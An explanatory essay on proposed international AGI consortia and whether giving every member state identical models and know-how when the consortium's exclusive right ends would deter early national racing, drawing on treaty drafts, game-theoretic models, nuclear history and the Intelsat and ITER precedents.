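# Giving every member state the same models and know-how when an AGI consortium ends

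## An exclusive AGI consortium and what happens as its end approaches

An AGI consortium is a proposed body of several states that would jointly develop the most capable general-purpose AI and hold the exclusive right to do so. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, loosely a system that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. The idea appeals because a single shared project would have no competitors to outrun, so it could slow down or stop when its systems looked unsafe. The exclusive right might last only for a limited period, and the date or event that ends it is called the sunset.

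Each member of an AGI consortium can see its sunset coming and may prepare to be ahead of the others when it arrives. One suggested remedy is an equal endowment, in which every member receives identical copies of the final models and the know-how behind them at the sunset. No published treaty draft appears to spell out such a rule, and no AGI consortium exists to test it. A few proposals do set some of the terms on which a consortium might run and end.

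An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. Training and running models takes compute, meaning specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity they use. Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP. To reproduce or improve a model, a state also needs know-how: code, data, training recipes, research results and staff skill. Part of that skill is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and cannot fully write down.

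### Who would build AGI, and who would hold it

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed making MAGIC the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Signatory states would ban training runs above a set size outside MAGIC, with a suggested starting threshold of 10^24 FLOP, and would require cloud-computing companies to block them. They would also track AI chips and deny them to states that stayed out or broke the rules.

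The scheme relies on compute because chips are physical objects that inspectors can find, and every method of building AI needs them. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that as algorithms become more efficient, dangerous models take less hardware to train, so the threshold has to keep falling to catch them.

MAGIC's members would share its benefits "equitably", starting with scientific results from specialised systems, such as medical discoveries, and later including the economic gains from general systems that MAGIC judged safe. But Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to vet its research findings before sharing them, even with researchers from signatory countries, and they expect states to find membership worthwhile without access to the internal work. They give no rule for who would keep the models if MAGIC closed.

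*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a Forethought research note by the philosopher William MacAskill, gives a more detailed design and includes a plain-English draft treaty in its appendix. He models the new body, which he calls Intelsat for AGI, on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that ran early communications satellites. He describes the note as work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong.

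The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of advanced chips. Other states could buy in, and the draft treaty names China among those invited. Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10^27 FLOP without the organisation's approval, a threshold a thousand times higher than MAGIC's.

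Votes follow equity. The United States would hold 52%, the other eight founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing 10%. Later investors, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%, though companies would get no vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has on its own. Releasing the weights of a model counts as a major decision and needs two-thirds of the vote. (In the main text of the note MacAskill adds a second condition, the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, which does not reappear in the draft treaty.)

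If every share carried a vote, the United States and all the other founders together would have 67%, barely enough to release the weights. Everyone except the United States would have 48%, so no coalition could release them against American wishes. Until such a vote, each founder would hold at most an encrypted part of the weights, and the organisation would own the models. Under Forethought's draft, membership brings profits, influence and the ability to buy frontier chips, but it does not entitle members to a copy of the model at any point, even when the consortium ends.

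### How long it would last

MAGIC has no end date. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a follow-up paper, contains a draft statement for governments to adopt that describes MAGIC as "a long-term solution".

MacAskill's treaty sets up an interim arrangement and requires the members to make "definitive arrangements" within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when a system counted as AGI. An announcement in 2032 would give the members until 2037, while one in 2042 would give them only until 2045. The draft contains no fallback if they fail to agree, so the deadline only requires them to renegotiate, and the exclusive right might continue afterwards, change hands or lapse. The committee's decision would probably be bitterly contested, since it would start the five-year period.

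*AI 2040*, by the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, gives the fullest timetable in a scenario called "Plan A". Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the plan's six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The group presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, declare where their chips are and temporarily halt new training. Training resumes in the early 2030s under a limit on capability that both countries raise together. Around 2035, when AI matches the best human experts at almost everything, they pause development. It restarts in 2040 and leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, which would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

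The "Consortium countries" in Plan A, mentioned in a passage that the review *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes, are states that regulate their own companies under mutual inspection, not a consortium in MAGIC's sense. Many firms in many countries continue to build comparable systems, and they publish their research methods but keep their weights closed. Plan A is useful for the problem of the sunset because it has a timetable and because much thought went into the deal's ending.

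Even their 2040 date for the end of the pause is a guess. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, the pause can continue indefinitely if researchers have not yet solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that superintelligence follows so soon after 2040 only to serve the narrative.

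Plan A favors ending the exclusive arrangement on the view that it would end anyway. A passage reproduced in *A short summary of AI 2040* cites the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals and fell apart after about thirty years. It would be better, the passage argues, for the race to resume early under good conditions than late in a chaotic scramble. Alexander adds that chips and algorithms improve every year, and once a university's hardware is enough to train a dangerous system, no government can be confident that another is not hiding one. This is where MAGIC's falling threshold eventually leads. An exclusive right that depends on counting chips therefore becomes unenforceable over time, even if the treaty has no expiry date.

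*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes the opposite approach. It proposes postponing superintelligence until adequate safeguards exist, potentially for decades, with no joint project to build it. Leaving out an end date has limited benefit, because treaties of unlimited duration can end too. The commentary on *Article XV*, the withdrawal and duration clause of a draft treaty against superintelligence, lists ways this has happened: a new treaty superseded the old one, as with the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, or enough parties withdrew to make the treaty ineffective. Members of an open-ended consortium would still expect it to end, but they would not know when.

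### Why a known date invites an early start

None of these proposals examines how a fixed end date would affect members' incentives in the period before it, so the analysis below is inferred from the proposals' terms rather than taken from published findings.

Anticipatory racing means preparing or starting a national AGI programme before the consortium's sunset in order to be ahead when it comes. Suppose such a programme needs three years of building before it can train anything better than the consortium's last model. If two members both wait for the sunset, they both reach that point three years after it. If one starts two years early, it gets there two years before the other. The other member can foresee this, so it starts early too. Neither then has a lead, and each has a reason to start even earlier.

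What holds a member back is the risk of getting caught. Let *r* be the number of years left before the sunset, *b* the yearly value of belonging to the consortium, *p* the chance that the others detect the cheating and expel the cheat, and *V* the value of a head start. An early start pays when

V > p × b × r.

The right-hand side shrinks to zero as the sunset approaches, because an expelled member has less to lose, but the left-hand side does not shrink. With the invented values *b* = 10, *p* = 1/2 and *V* = 20, cheating becomes worthwhile once fewer than four years remain.

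The problem gets worse if every member makes this calculation. Once they all expect cooperation to collapse four years before the sunset, they no longer have the benefits of those last four years to lose. The same calculation then puts the collapse at eight years before the sunset, then twelve, and so on back to the signing. Game theorists call this backward induction. It is hard to imagine governments reasoning all the way back, and they can't take the first step if nobody knows the end date. But the milder conclusion, that restraint weakens as the end approaches, requires much less of this reasoning.

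The result depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that expulsion is the only punishment. If a state caught cheating also faces a penalty *F* that outlasts the sunset, cheating pays only when V > p × (b × r + F). With *F* at 40 in the example, cheating does not pay at any date. *Article XV* contains roughly this type of penalty: a state that has withdrawn from the treaty remains exposed to "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. A consortium whose exclusive right has lawfully expired would find such a penalty harder to arrange, because racing would then be legal and members could punish only what a state did before the expiry.

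The second assumption is that the first-mover advantage, the expected gain from having a capability before one's rivals, is large. Nobody knows how large it would be for AGI. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* describes two possibilities. The winner might take everything, or the group in third place might merely end up with billionaires where the winners have trillionaires. In the second case, *V* may be too small to justify the risk.

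Much early preparation would not break the rules. Forethought's draft restricts large training runs but lists being able to buy frontier chips among the benefits of membership. A member could fill data centres with those chips, use them for permitted work, train engineers and wait. MAGIC's rules are tighter. They include chip tracking and contracts that stop its scientists from joining similar projects after they leave, though it is unclear what those contracts would mean after MAGIC ended.

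In a breakout, a member goes beyond lawful preparation and departs from the agreement, secretly or openly, to get ahead. Whether this works depends on the response window, which is the time the other members have to act before the breakout succeeds. Alexander reports the Plan A team's estimates that inspectors could locate about 98.5% of existing AI chips and that a secret project running on the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Those estimates are reassuring for a deal with no fixed end. A sunset makes the secret project's task easier, because it only has to be somewhat ahead on the day the agreement ends, rather than win while the agreement holds.

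The race that follows could also be faster than the one the consortium prevented. In the interview, Kokotajlo warned that states that resumed racing after a failed deal might have ten or even a hundred times more compute than when they signed, and AI progress depends heavily on compute. Plan A proposes destroying the data centres built since the deal, which would return everyone to roughly where they began. An equal endowment would instead give everyone the latest model.

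### What the remedy has to get right

An equal endowment is meant to lower *V* in the inequality. If every member will own the consortium's best model on the last day, a state gains nothing from a secretly trained model that is no better. The rule might also raise *F* if the treaty let members withhold the endowment from a state they caught cheating.

Giving every member state the same models and know-how may not remove the motive to race. A state may still want a lead in whatever comes after the final model, and it can't tell what the others are doing with the knowledge they share. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined that the United States and China both knew an extremely efficient recipe for superintelligence. Either could run it secretly, and the commenter asked what would then keep the deal stable.

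The rule also causes proliferation, the spread of dangerous capability to more holders through transfer, theft or leaks. Plan A advises against publicly releasing the weights of the most advanced models. *A short summary of AI 2040* warns that users would strip out the safeguards and that terrorists could get help with biological weapons. It also warns that a covert project would start from the released model; in the default projection, only two months separate AI that outperforms top experts from superintelligence. A transfer to a few governments is much narrower than a public release, but each government that receives the weights is one more place from which they can leak or be stolen.

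Members with identical weights will still have unequal power if one of them has enough compute to run a hundred times as many copies as the others. Forethought's draft puts half of the project's own compute on American soil, under kill switches that all the founding members can use while the organisation lasts. It does not settle who gets the chips or the switches once the interim arrangement ends.

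## What exactly would be equal

Even if a treaty promised every member the same models and know-how, someone would still have to list what the package contains when the consortium ended, and the members would have to agree on what makes two packages equal. The list below is an inference from what a laboratory needs to build and run a model. The judgements about what members could copy and check are also inferences.

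### The parts of an endowment

| Part | Can members copy it? | Can they check that it is complete? | Is it any use without the other parts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, exactly | They can confirm that all copies match, but not that no better model exists | Yes, given compute and the software that runs the model |
| Training code and data | Yes, unless someone outside the consortium owns the data | Only by training the model again | Only to people who can follow it and have the compute |
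| Unpublished research results | Yes, if someone wrote them down | No | Yes, to a laboratory that already trains models |
| Safety methods and tests | Mostly | Partly, by repeating the tests | Very little without the weights |
| Staff who return home | No | Members can count people but not what they know | Yes, but they work faster with the code and records |

Weights are the easiest part to hand over equally. They are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy can compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the file changes. If every member's copy gives the same hash, the copies are identical. But the consortium might still have a better model on a server that only a few staff know about. To look for one, members would need records of every large training run, and would have to compare the compute those runs used with the compute needed to train the models they received.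 Unexplained compute would suggest a hidden model, though it could also come from a failed run whose weights nobody kept.

A hash can also confirm that copies of code and data are identical, but a training recipe can lack a step and still look complete. The only full test is to train the model again and compare the results, which costs about as much as the original run. A small trial run would catch crude omissions but might miss a setting that matters only at full scale.

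A laboratory can use unpublished results to decide what to try next and, perhaps more usefully, what not to try. A record of a thousand failed experiments could save a newcomer years. Unpublished results are also the easiest part to hold back, because a researcher can keep a good idea to herself in the consortium's last six months without leaving a trace, whereas a secret training run uses electricity and chips.

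Members can check safety methods somewhat better, because each can run the consortium's tests on its own copy and compare the results. Sharing these methods has a known drawback. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) recalls American cooperation with the Soviet Union on permissive action links, a technology for keeping control over nuclear weapons, and warns that helping to make Chinese AI safer could also make it more capable. RAND suggests that it may be wiser to stick to nontechnical topics such as incident reporting. Much of that caution doesn't apply when every member receives the same models, because the members get the capability anyway, and withholding the safety methods would leave them with a powerful model and fewer means of controlling it. The concern still applies to the next model, because a technique that makes AI follow instructions more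 reliably also makes it more useful.

### What the documents leave out

Staff matter because they carry the tacit knowledge, which Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, researchers at the University of Edinburgh, contrast with explicit knowledge. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes their definition of explicit knowledge as whatever people can put into words or symbols, and therefore store and copy without meeting. Weights, code and reports are all explicit.

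MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that tacit knowledge is crucial even in nuclear weapons design, which rests on well-understood physics. They concluded that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, the weapons would in an important sense be uninvented, and a later generation would partly have to reinvent them.

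The early history of Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, shows how much harder it can be to build something than to explain how it works. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the physicist Robert Serber explained the idea of the bomb to new recruits in five lectures in April 1943. The first plans for the laboratory allowed for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Much of the extra work was on problems that had looked trivial beforehand, such as moulding high explosive without cracks or bubbles.

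*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article by MacKenzie and Spinardi, describes how two countries then tried to copy the American bomb. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet designers set out simply to copy it. Even with some of the best physicists in Europe and Stalin's full backing, they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to make the original. Britain also tried to copy the bomb. Although several British scientists had worked on the original, the British effort took longer than the Manhattan Project and produced a significantly different design.

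These cases probably make the problem look worse than it is. As MacKenzie and Spinardi say, part of the Soviet delay came from producing plutonium in a country wrecked by war, so missing skill does not explain all of the four years. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a trio who submitted a design in 1967 after three years of part-time work. A weapons designer at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang". They never had to build it, which was the part Los Alamos had struggled with, but even MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device fairly quickly. Tacit knowledge seems to affect how fast and how well a newcomer succeeds more than whether it succeeds.

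An AGI endowment also differs from Fuchs's papers because it includes the finished product. A member needs no hands-on experience to copy the weights and little to run them. Training the model again or building a better one takes more experience, but the model could help even with that. If it matches people across nearly all intellectual work, it can explain the consortium's code and do many of the jobs that would otherwise require experienced staff.

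Nuclear weapons designers had large computer programs that held much of their field's knowledge, but those MacKenzie interviewed insisted that the programs did not replace their judgement. One said that the programs accounted for at most 95% of the physics and sometimes only half. An AGI could do research, which those programs could not, so the know-how gap after the consortium ends might be much smaller than nuclear history suggests. Some gap would remain, because the model could draw only on what someone had recorded or what it could work out from new experiments, which require compute.

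### Five meanings of equality

Members could agree on the contents of the package and still disagree about what makes them equal. "Equal" might mean any of the following:

1. Equal use: every member has the same right to send requests to a model that runs on someone else's computers.
2. Equal copies: every member holds the same weights.
3. Equal ability to reproduce: every member can train the model again and go on to train its successor.
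4. Equal scale: every member can run as many copies, as fast, as any other.
5. Equal power: every member ends up with the same economic, military and political strength as a result.

Each of these can exist without the next. Customers on the same plan with an AI company have equal use of its models but no copy of them. People who download an openly released model have equal copies, but they usually cannot retrain it because the developer kept the data. States with the same know-how may have very different numbers of chips. Even with equal numbers of chips, one state might have more factories, soldiers and laboratories for acting on the models' output.

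An equal endowment would give every member state the same models and know-how. The shared know-how would only partly equalize their ability to reproduce the models, because that also requires skilled people and compute. The endowment would not guarantee equal scale or equal power.

The case for the rule often requires equal power, however. The rule is supposed to reduce the value of a head start (*V* in the earlier inequality), and a government will judge that value by what it can do to its rivals and what they can do to it. Members that expect to run far fewer copies than a rival therefore have a good reason to spend the last years before the sunset buying chips. A more modest argument requires only equal copies. With those, no member would find, the day after the sunset, that a rival's inherited model could do something its own could not do at all. That would remove one of the more frightening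 outcomes, but it would not show that members had nothing left to race for.

### How it differs from sharing profits, benefits or weights with the world

A profit share is the easiest arrangement to tell apart from an equal endowment. Members of MacAskill's proposed organisation would earn money from their equity and could grow rich without learning how the models work.

Benefit sharing is a broader term. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines it as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. The report describes three ways to do this. States or companies can share the resources for building AI, such as compute, data, talent and information about training methods. They can share access to finished systems through applications,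 hosted models or open release. Or they can share the money, for example a portion of company profits or tax revenue. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) adds that benefit sharing is deliberate, unlike the spread of technology through markets. Its example is the Windfall Clause, a proposal that AI companies commit in advance to giving away part of any extraordinary profits.

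An equal endowment would use some of the same methods as benefit sharing, because it hands over both training information and finished systems, but its purpose and recipients are different. Two of the three motives for benefit sharing that Dennis and colleagues list are growth and technological self-determination in poorer countries. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) likewise starts from the billions of people who may miss out on AI, especially in the Global Majority, a term for the countries outside the rich West. Benefit sharing with these aims succeeds if the recipients are better off than before, even if they remain far behind. An equal endowment goes to the consortium's own members, several of which may be rich, and it fails if one of them ends up well ahead of the others.

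The third motive in the report is geopolitical and more relevant to the sunset. Dennis and colleagues suggest that leading states could make access conditional on compliance with safety rules, but they also warn that powerful states could use such conditions to coerce weaker ones. Access to a hosted model suits both purposes because the host can switch it off. With an endowment, members can threaten to withhold the package only until they deliver it. This would appeal to a small state that fears coercion, but it removes a way to enforce safety rules after the sunset.

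Public release reaches more recipients but usually gives them less, because developers who publish weights often withhold the training data and research record. Anyone can download the weights, including private individuals and states that did not join the consortium. Members would still have equal copies, but they would have no advantage over outsiders, which removes one reason to join.

### What Intelsat and ITER members were entitled to

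On paper, the rules of two existing projects come fairly close to giving members an equal endowment. One is Intelsat. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), early members' investment bought them satellite service, a financial return, a chance at contracts, the right to own ground stations, and free access to all inventions and technical data.

The Special Agreement of 1964 set the terms for Intelsat's interim period (FCDO, 1966). Members could use inventions and data from Intelsat's development contracts without paying royalties, but only for equipment in Intelsat's own satellite system. The clause excluded launchers. According to Forethought, the United States government had a monopoly on launcher technology, which was also militarily sensitive because the same rockets could carry nuclear warheads. So a European member might learn how to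 build the satellite and still depend on the United States to launch it. Similarly, a state with a copy of an AGI would depend on others if it had no computers to run it on.

The permanent rules, which members signed from 1971, were somewhat looser. Under INTELSAT's Operating Agreement, use of the technology remained free for the organisation's satellites and the ground stations that worked with them. A member could also use it for any other purpose on "fair and reasonable" terms agreed with the owner, normally the contractor that had done the work. All members had to receive the same terms of access, though the governing board could approve exceptions to some of the rules.

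Intelsat's members kept their technical rights when the interim period ended, because the 1964 agreement extended those rights to any later arrangements. MacAskill's draft borrows Intelsat's interim stage but includes no equivalent right to the models. However, Intelsat's members were continuing a joint project, and the rights were not designed for members who would split up and compete.

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor in France. Its seven members are the European Union (through its atomic energy community), China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Under the ITER agreement's annex on intellectual property (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006), the ITER Organization must license whatever it invents to every member on equal terms, irrevocably and without royalties, for fusion research. Members must also grant each other similar licences for publicly funded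 research. For commercial fusion, they must offer each other terms at least as good as those they give outsiders. For uses outside fusion, the annex only encourages them to make deals.

These licences survive the end of the agreement, which makes ITER the better precedent for a sunset. They also survive a member's withdrawal, but an AGI consortium could hardly copy that clause. A member could leave early and keep rights to everything produced so far, so the threat of losing the endowment would no longer deter anyone from leaving.

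Under ITER's annex, know-how can count as intellectual property only if it is written down or otherwise documented, so the agreement doesn't cover tacit knowledge. Members also have a weaker duty to share trade secrets they brought with them than to share joint inventions. If other members need such a secret for their own research, its owner must use its "best efforts" to license it commercially or sell them the part that contains it. An AGI consortium that began with the private methods of a few leading companies would face this problem from the start.

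ITER's sharing also relies on members to declare what they have. *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property* (Takano, 2016) describes a central database where the members' agencies and their contractors register inventions, and yearly meetings where specialists review the database's status. This may be good enough for fusion, where no member expects a hidden invention to determine its standing in the world. In an AGI consortium that is about to end, the same system would depend on honest declarations from states with a strong reason to hide something.

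Both organisations allow free use only for a specific purpose, a particular satellite system in one case and fusion research in the other. A treaty could likewise limit an AGI endowment to civilian use, but a member could use the same weights to manage hospital records and to plan a military campaign, and outsiders would struggle to tell which it was doing. In practice, members would be able to use the models for any purpose.

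### Two members on the last day

Suppose one member has no large data centre, only 1,000 AI chips in various laboratories. Assume that the final model took 10^27 operations to train, the size above which MacAskill's draft requires approval, and that each chip manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Training the model again would take

10^27 ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^9 seconds,

or about 79 years. A member with 100,000 of the same chips would need less than ten months. The chip speed is only a round figure, but no plausible correction would rescue the smaller member.

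The member has received everything the rule promises, but it still cannot reproduce the model. It can run some copies, adapt them to its own language and laws, and test their safety itself, and the former consortium cannot take away its access. It could also rent computers abroad for larger jobs, but the country hosting them could then deny it access, which would return it to something like equal use. It would therefore be sensible for the member to buy chips before the sunset.

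Suppose another member supplied 1,000 of the consortium's 2,000 researchers. Every member receives identical files, but this one also gets back half of the people who know how to use them. By headcount alone, it has as much tacit knowledge as all the other members combined.

The British experience suggests that the count is too simple. British scientists contributed a great deal at Los Alamos. MacKenzie reports that most of the intuitive understanding of implosion, the method used in the plutonium bomb, came from discussions with one of them, Geoffrey Taylor. Britain still needed longer than the original project to build its own bomb. One likely reason is that Los Alamos gave its recruits narrow tasks, so the knowledge needed to build the weapon was spread across a large organisation and no individual had all of it. Half the staff of an AGI consortium might amount to a working laboratory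 if they came from every team, and to much less if most of them had worked on data.

States do not own their researchers, who may stay where they are or move to whichever country offers the best pay and the most compute. If they move, the member with the largest data centres would gain much of the skill, regardless of which states had supplied the researchers.

A consortium could try to even out its members' skills while it lasts. Intelsat made a small start by letting members nominate technicians to help assess designs and specifications. An AGI consortium could go further and rotate staff until every member had people with experience of each important job. It would probably have to pass over some better-qualified candidates, and more people could leak secrets. Members can exchange files on the last day, but skill takes years to build, so the rotation would have to happen while the exclusive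 right was still in force, and it would also train any member planning a breakout.

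## The argument that equal endowments remove the motive to race

The case for an equal endowment has three premises:

1. States prepare early because they expect someone to be ahead at the sunset.
2. If every member receives identical models and know-how, no one will be ahead.
3. A state that cannot gain a lead will not pay for a secret programme.

If all three premises are true, an early start costs money, risks expulsion and gains nothing, so members wait. No published source seems to present the argument in these steps, so the premises are a reconstruction. The relevant material is a handful of formal models, one laboratory experiment and a nuclear plan that no government carried out.

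### Why states would start early

A state might start early because it fears that a rival will be ahead, or because it wants to be ahead itself. An equal endowment mainly addresses the first motive.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers that nobody race and races only if it believes others will. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. A promise of identical models is a kind of reassurance, which can end a trust dilemma. But Katzke and Futerman assume that states mostly want to survive. A state that wants to dominate would see the endowment as an obstacle and look for something its rivals would not receive.

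Some experimental evidence suggests that people take more risks when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played in pairs and repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development brought faster progress and more immediate pay, but it built up a risk to the player that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Players chose it more often when they were behind or after their opponent had chosen it, and less often when they were ahead. This fits the idea that states race out of fear. However, the findings come from exploratory analysis, and the players were not governments and did not know when the game would end, so they could not plan around a fixed date.

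To have a motive to race, states must also believe that a lead is worth having. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage only if it arrived as a sudden leap and could defeat nuclear deterrence. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) says it is not obvious that the winner would gain such an advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions the view that espionage could make any lead short-lived. Espionage would then achieve part of what the endowment is meant to achieve. The paper adds that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to use force in a crisis. Governments act on what they believe, so academic doubts about the advantage will not necessarily stop them from racing.

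A state might also start a national programme early because it doubts that the endowment will arrive. The consortium could collapse a year before the sunset, or the member that contributed most could refuse to hand over the models. A national programme would give the state a fallback in either case. Such a state would be easier to reassure if it received part of the endowment earlier, instead of being promised all of it on the last day.

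### The strategic balance of 1946

American officials and their advisers faced a similar problem after the Second World War. The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and the plants that turn it into bomb material. Each plant had to stand on some country's soil, and that country could seize it. The drafters did not expect guards to prevent a seizure, since any United Nations force would be little more than a token.

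The proposal was instead to spread the plants and stockpiles among nations to maintain a "strategic balance", under a plan written into the Authority's charter. If one nation seized what was on its territory, the others would have similar plants on theirs, and the seizure "need not place them at a disadvantage". The balance was also intended for the case in which the Authority itself collapsed. That makes it an early precedent for the equal endowment, because both are meant to let an international monopoly end without leaving one nation far ahead.

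The 1946 design is better in one respect, because each nation would already have had plants within its borders and nobody would have had to deliver anything at the end. An AGI consortium could copy this by keeping full copies of its models in data centres in several member states from the start, though this would also make a breakout easier.

The balance was only one part of the plan in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. The plan also barred nations from mining uranium or building their own separation plants for any purpose, and the report argued that a secret programme running from the mine to the bomb would be too large to hide. It called for stockpiles to be small and, where practicable, in a form unsuitable for bombs. A nation that seized the plants on its territory would have given a clear warning and still had work to do before it had weapons. An equal endowment hands over a finished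 product and, on its own, prohibits nothing. The report held that the danger of atomic war would remain very great as long as nations competed in atomic energy at all, so it probably does not support relying on equal shares to make competition safe.

The balance would also have taken years to build. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which other governments could also read, assured its American readers that if the plan broke down in the meantime, the necessary facilities would still be in the United States, which would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

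The plan was never tried. Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman chose to present it to the United Nations, changed its terms, and the Soviet Union rejected the result, according to the Nuclear Museum's introduction to Acheson's covering letter. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International control of powerful technology*, conclude from the episode that radical schemes of this kind can win broad support, but that it can be "tenuous and cynical". So we know that serious people thought a balance would reassure rivals, but not whether it would have.

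### What happens when rivals share the prize

The closest formal version of the argument is by Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two states are racing to deploy AGI. Let *A* be the value of a working AGI, *π* the chance that it is safe, *I* the cost of deploying it and *D* the damage to each state if it is unsafe. The runner-up receives a share *S* of the benefits. The state that deploys first can expect

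(1 − S)πA − (1 − π)D − I,

and the runner-up can expect

SπA − (1 − π)D.

The damage is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. However terrible the disaster, it gives neither state a reason to let the other go first. Going first is better whenever

A > I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π).

Suppose that deployment costs 10 and the AGI has an even chance of being safe. If the runner-up gets nothing, a state will want to go first once the AGI is worth more than 20. If the runner-up gets a quarter of the benefits, the threshold rises to 40, and if it gets 40%, the threshold is 100. With an equal split, neither state gains by going first, however valuable the AGI is, so each can decide on the merits whether the system is safe enough.

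Rough equality may not be enough. Tan calculates the share at which a state's threshold matches the one best for both states together. With the same numbers, that share is about 45% if a disaster causes each state a loss of 100, and 49.5% if the loss is 1,000.

This supports an equal endowment less than it seems to, because Tan's *S* is a share of whatever benefits the winner's AGI brings, which a treaty would redistribute afterwards. An endowment splits equally only what the consortium has already built. If a member later trains a better model on its own, the endowment gives the others no share in it, and *S* for that model is back to zero.

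The endowment has an advantage over a promise to share future gains. In Tan's model the winner dominates the loser in every field, so it is hard to see who would make the winner keep that promise. Members that already hold the models do not depend on the winner's goodwill, at least for what those models can do.

Tan also considers verification without sharing. Monitoring reduces the pressure to race while neither state is close to finishing, but a state that can see its rival about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system first. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with sharing. The planned end of a consortium could cause the same kind of rush, since everyone knows when the restraint will stop.

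### The sums for a secret programme

A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows what the endowment does to a single member's decision. Being first at the sunset is worth 100. A secret programme costs 10, and there is a 30% chance that the other members detect it and impose penalties worth 40. The expected cost is

10 + 0.3 × 40 = 22.

Suppose that, without an endowment, the programme raises the member's chance of being first by 50 percentage points. That increase is worth 50, which is 28 more than the programme costs.

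With an endowment, most of the programme's results will duplicate what every member receives, so the programme helps only if it finds something more. If any such result would put the member first in the race, the programme is worthwhile only when the chance of getting one exceeds 22%.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses much the same test to compare agreements on AI. By that test, the most stable agreement is the one under which defecting first raises a state's chance of winning the least. An endowment that cuts this increase from 50 percentage points to 15 would therefore be a large improvement.

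The cut would probably be largest for programmes that start early. The consortium has more staff and compute than any secret programme, so it is likely to rediscover a technique that a member found five years before the consortium ends, but it may not have time to rediscover one found in the last six months. The rule may therefore do more to delay secret work than to prevent it.

An endowment could also make being first less valuable. If the runner-up has a model nearly as good, a lead might be worth 40 instead of 100, and the same programme would need a 55% chance of success. The size of this drop depends on how much a small lead matters. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of winning. If AI can speed up its own development,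 a lead of a few months when the consortium ends might be decisive, and the value of being first would stay close to 100.

### A floor without a ceiling

The main objection to the argument is that an equal endowment guarantees each member a minimum but does not limit what a member can add. Identical endowments leave no one ahead only if members have nothing else. A private addition keeps its value, and when everything else is equal, it puts the member who has it ahead.

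Additions can also be much cheaper than a full programme, because a member that will inherit the consortium's model does not need to build a rival to it. A few researchers could use small experiments to develop a better training method, then apply it to the inherited model after the sunset. Suppose such a team costs 2 and has a 10% chance of detection, with the same penalty of 40. Its expected cost is 6, so it needs only a 6% chance of a useful result to break even.

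| Case | Chance of gaining a lead | Expected gain | Expected cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full programme, no endowment | 50% | 50 | 22 | +28 |
| Full programme, equal endowment | 15% | 15 | 22 | −7 |
| Small team, equal endowment | 10% | 10 | 6 | +4 |
| Small team, equal endowment, 50% chance of detection | 10% | 10 | 22 | −12 |

In this example, the endowment stops the full programme but not the small team. It may even encourage the team, because the team's idea is of little use without a state-of-the-art model to apply it to, and the treaty guarantees one.

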